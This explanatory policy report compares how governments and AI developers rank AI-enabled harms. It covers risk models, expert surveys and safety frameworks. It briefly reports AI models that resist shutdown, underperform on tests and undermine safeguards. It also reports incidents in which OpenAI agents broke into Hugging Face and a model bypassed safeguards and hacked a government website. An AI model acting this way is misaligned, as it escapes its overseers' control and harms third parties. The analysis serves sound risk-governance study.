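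Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, concludes that governments should choose a whole portfolio of defences, as investors do, because the same uncertainty can affect several of them. Suppose the grid and hospital programmes don't overlap, but both rely on the same tool for detecting intruders. If the tool doesn't work, both programmes fail. A society that minds one large loss more than two small ones may prefer to pair the grid programme with the fraud programme, even though fraud has a lower average benefit. Cox finds that real scoring systems in homeland security and computer security don't account for such connections. Under Martin and Pindyck's hurdle rate, the value of a defence also depends on which others society has.

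A government choosing among 24 possible programmes has almost 17 million combinations, which a computer can compare quickly. Estimating how the programmes interact is harder, because they form 276 pairs. A practical compromise is to start with the ranked list and then check the few pairs that obviously share staff, suppliers or software.

### Modelling an attack step by step

All these methods need estimates of the damage, and past records are a poor guide if AI is changing the attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to solve this by breaking an attack into parts and estimating how AI affects each. They choose representative scenarios, divide each into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on hacking tests, ask experts how each level of capability would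 change each part, and combine the answers. For deliberate attacks, the basic formula is

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For the hospital ransomware in the example, suppose 200 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, and each success costs $50 million. To succeed, an attempt must get into the network (40% do), spread through it (25% of those) and lock the files before anyone intervenes (40% of those). The chance of success is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 4%, so 160 of the 4,000 attempts succeed each year and cost $8 billion in total.

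Suppose AI attracts another 100 groups and raises the chance of getting in to 60%. The damage rises to $18 billion. A programme that halves that damage would prevent $9 billion instead of $4 billion, so hospital ransomware would move from third to first in the ranking by marginal benefit.

Murray and colleagues say such models can show which steps hold attackers back, so defenders can put scarce resources there. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the same use. In the hospital example, halving the chance of success at any one step halves the total damage, so defenders should look for the step where this takes the fewest resources. A model can also show which uncertain estimate affects the result most and therefore deserves more research.

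A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made about 50 estimates about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, with a lowest and highest plausible value for each estimate. The experts then discussed their answers and made a second set. This work was so slow that the team used an AI model to simulate five different experts for the other eight kinds of attack.

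The estimates are very wide. In the one scenario that both groups considered, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were higher than the simulated experts', in some cases by a factor of ten or more. The human estimates also had such a long upper tail that the average lay above the middle half of the range. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' figures implied that the best AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful. The team thinks this is partly because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the original data.

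Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. That would be reasonable if the errors were similar in every scenario. Nobody has checked whether they are, because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario. The models also leave out how defenders might respond, so they estimate what attackers gain from AI but not what a defence would achieve for its cost. A government would need to estimate that too before ranking its options by marginal benefit.

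The method also probably underestimates rare, extreme damage, and its scenarios are too narrow to add up to a total for all cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues expect the method to work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it suits gradual harms such as disruption of the labour market.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add a total of $67.90 billion of harm. This estimate is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, since the paper also tests baselines for existing harm that range from $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year. Still, a published calculation lets critics point to the number they reject, which they can't do with a label such as "high risk".

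### What experts rank highest

Another approach is to survey experts about many risks at once. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts. Participants estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over five years. Harm counted as "catastrophic" if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

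The experts considered one future in which governments and companies do nothing new about AI risks and another in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These are the experts' average estimates of the chance of a catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Nothing new (95% confidence interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
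| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The order of these five means very little, because their average severity scores run from 3.49 to 3.44 on a five-point scale and the confidence intervals overlap. Individual experts also disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on that question but twentieth by severity.

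In the second future, pragmatic measures lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition by about ten percentage points, as much as for dangerous capabilities, but lower the chance from concentration of power by only seven. This might suggest putting more effort into competition than its original 16.6% would justify. But the experts may have had different measures in mind, and a higher starting estimate has more room to fall. The survey didn't cover what any measure would cost or whether it would work, so it can't replace a ranking by marginal benefit.

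The survey's probabilities may also be too high. People who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. Each respondent also rated only the risks they knew well, which left between 34 and 163 answers per risk. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for far worse disasters. The survey is better evidence that many specialists consider several risks serious than that any one risk should come first.

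### Choosing without trusted probabilities

Suppose experts disagree about whether the yearly chance of a pathogen attack in the example is 0.05% or 2%. The government could choose the plan with the smallest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what a plan prevents and what the best plan would have prevented. This is how three ways of spending the $2 billion compare.

| Spent on | Prevented if the chance is 0.05% | Prevented if it is 2% | Largest regret |
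|---|---|---|---|
| Grid and hospitals | $9 billion | $9 billion | $23 billion |
| Pathogen and grid | $5.6 billion | $29 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Pathogen only | $0.8 billion | $32 billion | $8.2 billion |

Dividing the money between the pathogen and the grid is never the best plan here, but its result is always close to the best. The government can see this without deciding which probability is right, though it must decide which probabilities to consider. If it also considers a 10% annual chance for the pathogen, spending everything on the pathogen has the smallest maximum regret, because the divided plan could then fall $35 billion short of the best plan. People who want money for a threat therefore have a reason to propose extreme scenarios, and someone has to judge whether those are plausible.

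Paying for better information about the threat may also be worthwhile. If the two original probabilities are equally likely, the divided plan prevents an average of $17.3 billion in harm a year. A government that knew which one was correct could choose the best plan for it and prevent an average of $20.5 billion, so the information is worth up to $3.2 billion a year. But waiting a year for it without any defence would cost $17.3 billion, more than five years of that gain. The government should fund the divided plan now and study the threat at the same time.

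Monitoring has to look for more than attacks, because even if the chance of one were 2% a year, there would be an 82% probability of none in ten years. More trials like the 2025 one with novices, or records of suspicious DNA orders, would provide better evidence. Cyberattacks and fraud, by contrast, happen every day, so the damage they cause can show within months whether an estimate was wrong.

A reserve is useful if new threats may appear before the next budget. Holding back the $1 billion for the grid would leave $5 billion of damage unprevented that year. Suppose the money could prevent $20 billion of damage if a new threat appeared, and the government couldn't use it for anything else. The reserve would then be worthwhile only if the chance of such a threat was above 25%. The government would also need something it could buy quickly, such as extra staff from security firms.

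Minimum funding for every serious threat protects against mistakes in the ranking. Suppose the government first gives $0.25 billion to each of the four threats, then spends the remaining $1 billion where it prevents the most harm. If the benefit of the first $1 billion for each threat rises in proportion to spending, the government now prevents $10.25 billion of harm instead of $11 billion. The minimum reduces the benefit by 7% if the government's estimates are right, and probably by less in practice, because the cheapest measures against a threat often do the most. It also ensures that every threat has people who understand it and could expand the work. This tradeoff seems worthwhile when the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

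Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that resilience suits such uncertainty because society can build it without first listing every possible failure. That is a good reason to include backups and emergency services in the minimum. But they also write that resilience is always to a given threat, so a government still has to decide which shocks it wants to survive.

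### What can wait for better AI

Priorities can also be set by asking which problems can wait. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years. Society would face many difficult decisions in quick succession, including about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and the treatment of digital minds, but it would also have much more capable AI to help with them. Some problems could therefore be left until that AI is available, and people could work on the others now.

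MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that waiting for AI to help doesn't work for every problem. Some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help. For others, the opportunity to act may close early. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space while none of them knows who would win a race to claim them. And people can't wait for AI to help make AI trustworthy if they would already have to trust it to use that help.

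In the invented example, the fraud programme is the best one to postpone. If AI will make fraud detection four times cheaper in two years, waiting until then costs $6 billion, but banks can compensate many of the victims. Postponing the pathogen programme for two years leaves a 1% chance of an attack during the wait at the original estimate, or 4% if the yearly risk is 2%. Deaths from an attack could not be reversed, and later AI might do little to shorten vaccine trials.

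The main objection to postponing work on a problem is that it can become irreversible without anyone noticing. If a small group uses AI to take control of the courts and the army, better AI may later show how to prevent this, but the people who wanted to prevent it will no longer have the power. Institutions that gradually hand decisions to AI could also lose the staff who know how to take those decisions back. Postponement also depends on someone acting later, and officials who are used to having no defence may not ask for one. A government that decides to wait should therefore set a date or a warning sign that will end the wait, and keep enough experts to recognise the sign.

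### Losses that cannot be undone

A risk of extinction can overturn any ranking by expected damage. Suppose the example includes a fifth threat, a loss of control over AI that would kill all eight billion people. Even at $1 million per life, far below the usual American figure, the loss would be $8 quadrillion. We cannot distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance per year from a 1 in 10 million chance with any survey or model, yet the first gives an expected damage of $80 billion, more than the other four threats combined, while the second gives $0.8 billion and puts the threat last.

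Many experts think the risk is much higher than either. At 0.3% over a decade, the level Jones used as a comparison, the expected damage is about $2,400 billion a year. A $1 billion programme would then prevent as much damage as the pathogen programme if it removed 1/400 of the risk. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for it.

As in Jones's model, though, the spending is worthwhile only if it works well enough. The size of a threat doesn't show that a particular project works, even though a large enough loss can seem to justify any project with a tiny chance of helping. Minimising regret doesn't solve this problem either. Any plan that leaves out the extinction threat has an enormous possible regret, so following the rule ends up meaning that all the other threats are ignored.

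Permanent losses short of extinction can also change the ranking. A disaster that permanently lowers income by $100 billion a year will have cost $1 trillion after ten years, and the total will keep rising, while a one-off loss of $100 billion stays at $100 billion.

A government can choose sensibly among measures against the same threat without a reliable estimate of how likely that threat is. If one measure removes 10% of the risk of losing control over AI and another removes 2% for the same money, the first is better whether the original risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. But the probability does affect how much money should move to these measures from defences against fraud or ransomware. The government has to rely on judgement for that decision, and keep a minimum level of spending on both loss of control and these everyday crimes in case its judgement is wrong.

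## Which AI-enabled harms do developers and governments choose to guard against?

Several institutions have already published judgements of this kind. AI developers list the dangers that would make them hold back a model, the European Union lists the risks that developers should assess, and governments and foundations set budgets. Most of these lists start with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and almost all leave out fraud and the slow harms.

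### What makes a developer hold back a model

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this type in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that rules in California, New York and the EU built on them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets explicit criteria for choosing harms and tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or could carry out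 the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too.

To join the tracked list, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow how close models are to causing it.
- **Severe:** it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
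- **Net new:** nobody could have done it at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can undo it.

OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on the list because the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get. The other four categories concern AI systems that act on their own or resist control: working for long periods without direction, copying themselves and resisting shutdown, underperforming on tests, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI thought its accounts of how autonomous systems might cause severe harm were not yet mature enough to set thresholds.

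This left unauthorised action only partly covered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A model that was poor at hacking could reach a threshold in another category without triggering those safeguards. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and The Straits Times reports that another OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Neither incident came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but both involved behaviour that the company had considered too poorly understood to track. In August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

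The 2025 thresholds are still in use. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published in September. On November 5, it released GPT-6 Cyber, the second model with that rating, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 since July) as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In February, it rewrote the policy around four of them: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on and give extensive access, and AI that automates research in fields where sudden progress could upset the global balance of power. The February version set no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricts who can use its strongest models for hacking.

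Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capability each would require. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. It also added one for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and described early work on models that might evade human control.

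Including a harm on one of these lists doesn't guarantee protection against it. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on competitors. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a developer to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

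### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI also used to track persuasion, and in 2024 it rated its o1 model "medium" in that category, one level below the rating that would have blocked release. It dropped the category in April 2025, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the decision the next day.

OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would continue to ban the use of its products for political manipulation, investigate influence operations, and support technical standards and state laws for recording where content comes from.

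OpenAI did not say which of the criteria persuasion failed. A campaign to swing an election is plausible, and it could count as net new because the definition includes doing an old thing at a much larger scale or lower cost. Persuasion is difficult but possible to measure. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that some training methods made a model up to about 50% more persuasive. It is much harder to measure how a change of opinion in an experiment would translate into damage to a country.

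Persuasion most clearly fails OpenAI's test of severity, which counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. An unfairly won election might not cause any of these on the required scale. Someone who considers an unfair election a severe harm in itself will therefore reject the definition, regardless of the evidence about AI.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its framework a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI's answer is partly convincing, since a threshold for its own models would do little about propagandists who can use small open-weight ones. But OpenAI could have kept persuasion in the framework as a research category, which it created for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. As it stands, nothing in the framework requires the company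 to keep checking whether the decision is still right.

### How manipulation returned

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's examples include concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

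OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the code and a similar Californian law. It returns harmful manipulation to the company's list of risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI defines no capability tiers for manipulation, whereas it defines three for each of the other risks, although most of those for loss of control are provisional. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and, unlike with the other risks, does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. It still believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

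The new document supplements the older one, which OpenAI (2026) says remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI has also changed the Model Spec, its public guide to how its models should behave, which now contains some of its rules on persuasion. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully reflect this version.

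The law has made OpenAI address manipulation again, though not yet in a way that could stop a release. The legal documents also use a lower bar for harm. In them, OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. That financial threshold is at least 200 times lower than the one in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. But the single-incident requirement may still exclude fraud. A million scams that cost $2,000 each add up to $2 billion, but no individual victim's loss would attract a regulator's attention.

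### What Britain is paying for

Budgets show priorities differently, because money spent on one threat can't be spent on another. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced the most detailed recent package. The table covers every item for which HM Treasury gave a total.

| Item | Government money |
|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million |
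| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120 million |
| Centre for finding vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the economy | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| **Security items together** | **£415 million** |
| Investment in British AI companies | £60 million |
| Public purchasing of AI research and development | £60 million |
| Local AI partnerships | £30 million |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million |
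| Chip design academy | £18 million |
| Prize for useful AI | £15 million |
| **All items** | **£621 million** |

Two thirds of the money is for security. Of that, biology gets 40%, cyber defence 31%, and AISI 29%. The division is approximate, because AISI also tests models for biological and cyber dangers, and the purchasing scheme includes some AI security work. HM Treasury gives no time period for most items, so the total can't be compared directly with an annual budget.

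The government says the AI Biosecurity Lab has up to £300 million in backing, but only a third of that is public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits are useful to a laboratory that uses AI models heavily, but they can't pay for a virologist's salary or a freezer. The companies also set the price of their own models, so honouring the promise may cost them much less than £200 million.

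The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Both should help against natural diseases as well as attacks, but the lab is a modest addition to existing work. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a £1 billion investment announced in 2025, about six times the new money for biosecurity.

No item in the package is specifically for fraud or manipulation, and HM Treasury does not explain why. Some of AISI's money may go towards countering them, since AISI works with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, although the government said in 2025 that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government funds research on job losses through the AI Economics Institute. It also promises £10 million a year to understand how AI will change work, but doesn't make clear whether this includes the institute's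 £23 million.

### Other budgets

The OpenAI Foundation has promised far more than Britain has, but it is hard to tell how much will go to defence. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, but gave no separate figure for resilience. The foundation's $25 billion commitment also combines resilience with curing diseases, so the foundation could meet it while spending most of the money on Alzheimer's research.

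Taylor's original plan included all of the resilience programme's four areas except cybersecurity. The choice of young people as an area is unusual, because none of the three developers' frameworks has a threshold for harm to this group. Taylor says the foundation started where concerns were already apparent and where early work could make a real difference. This reasoning is closer to a judgement about marginal benefit than OpenAI's five criteria are.

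American and European governments spend far less on testing AI models than on older hazards. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That year, the Strategic National Stockpile received about $980 million and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, about $2.9 billion. The European Commission's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for technical help with AI safety, including assessing the code's four risks. The Commission's health emergency department has €6 billion for 2022 to 2027.

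The comparison is rough because most of the larger bodies' work has nothing to do with AI. But a vaccine or a secure network helps whether or not an attacker used AI, so biological and cyber defence already have large budgets. Defence against AI systems that act without authorisation has no such existing budget. The £120 million for AISI is therefore unusually large for a government, even though it is less than Britain's new funding for biology.

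### What each institution covers

In the table, "yes" means that a developer has set a threshold that triggers safeguards, the EU code names the risk, or a funder has a programme for it. A "no" means only that the harm is missing from that list, and it may still be covered elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, forbids fraud in its terms of use. The Anthropic column is based on the company's February 2026 policy, and the Google DeepMind column is based on its September 2025 framework.

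| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code | UK package | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | £165 million | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | £130 million | Yes |
| Unauthorised action and loss of control | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Through AISI | Through model safety |
| Mass manipulation | Exploratory | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
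| Harm to young people | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Job losses | No | No | No | No | Research | Separate programme |
| Concentration of power | No | Partly | No | As an example | No | No |
| Fraud | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gradual handover of decisions to AI | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Of the harms that are already common, fraud has the emptiest row in the table, but other bodies deal with it. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000 each. This gives them a strong reason to stop scams, whether or not a criminal used AI. An AI developer sees only the small part of a scam that happens on its system, so it is sensible to leave most of the work to banks. This approach works less well where victims bear the loss themselves.

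Child sexual abuse material and faked intimate images are also handled mainly through other laws and by the platforms that host them. Tools to detect such images are fairly mature, and the harder problem is getting everyone to use them.

Responsibility for manipulation is less clear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that no company can sufficiently mitigate the dangers of advanced AI alone and calls for "a society-wide response" (quoted in TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*). In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to elections, so the work doesn't fall only on AI developers. In Britain, a developer can leave manipulation to society, but the government's package includes no money specifically for dealing with it.

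OpenAI has published its reasons for leaving gaps on persuasion and nuclear weapons, so others can check them. Nobody has offered a comparable argument for neglecting the gradual handover of decisions to AI. This harm would probably not meet OpenAI's criteria, because no test shows how close an institution is to losing the ability to do without AI. Yet it could be impossible to remedy, for the same reasons that make it risky to put off dealing with it. No regulator or agency is clearly responsible for preventing it across a whole society.

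Concentration of power gets a little more attention. The EU code includes it as an example for signatories to consider, and Anthropic mentions the global balance of power. But the developers and governments in the table are not well suited to guard against this harm, since they could be the ones to gain the power. Courts, competition authorities and legislatures seem better placed, though none of them has a mandate to do this for AI specifically.

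### Should the lists be longer?

Developers have a good case for keeping the list of harms that can stop a release short. For each harm it tracks, OpenAI has to describe how the harm would happen, set thresholds, test every relevant model, and have the safeguards checked. The company sets a high bar for adding harms to the list so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". A promise to halt development also needs a trigger that people can recognise. If OpenAI promised to stop when its models became bad for democracy, its managers could keep disagreeing about whether that had happened.

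A short list of harms also suits the measures that developers apply at the source, which can do more about biological attacks than about phishing or propaganda. Adding phishing and propaganda to the framework might take engineers away from the threats that only developers can address.

Criteria for deciding when to halt development are poor criteria for deciding which harms deserve any attention. A threat with a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage meets OpenAI's threshold for severity, and its expected damage is $2 billion a year. Scams that cost $10 billion every year do five times as much expected damage but may never meet that threshold. Someone should compare the two, whether or not developers should spend more on scams.

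The requirement that a harm be measurable can also reinforce itself. Developers and governments pay for tests of the harms on their lists, so those harms become easier to measure, while others stay hard to measure and continue to fail the requirement. For example, there are still no systematic figures on AI-enabled scams, although criminals have been running them for years. OpenAI's research categories are a reasonable way to address this problem, but the company has used them mostly for autonomous AI, and none covers a slow harm.

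A second, longer list with lighter duties would meet most of the objections. Developers would not have to delay a model over a harm on this list. They could publish regular counts of the scams and influence campaigns they detect, in a common format, and governments could ask banks, hospitals and ministries which decisions they can no longer make without AI. The counts would miss criminals who use open-weight models, and some institutions would give flattering answers, but a few years of this data would give developers and governments better grounds than they have now for including or excluding these harms.
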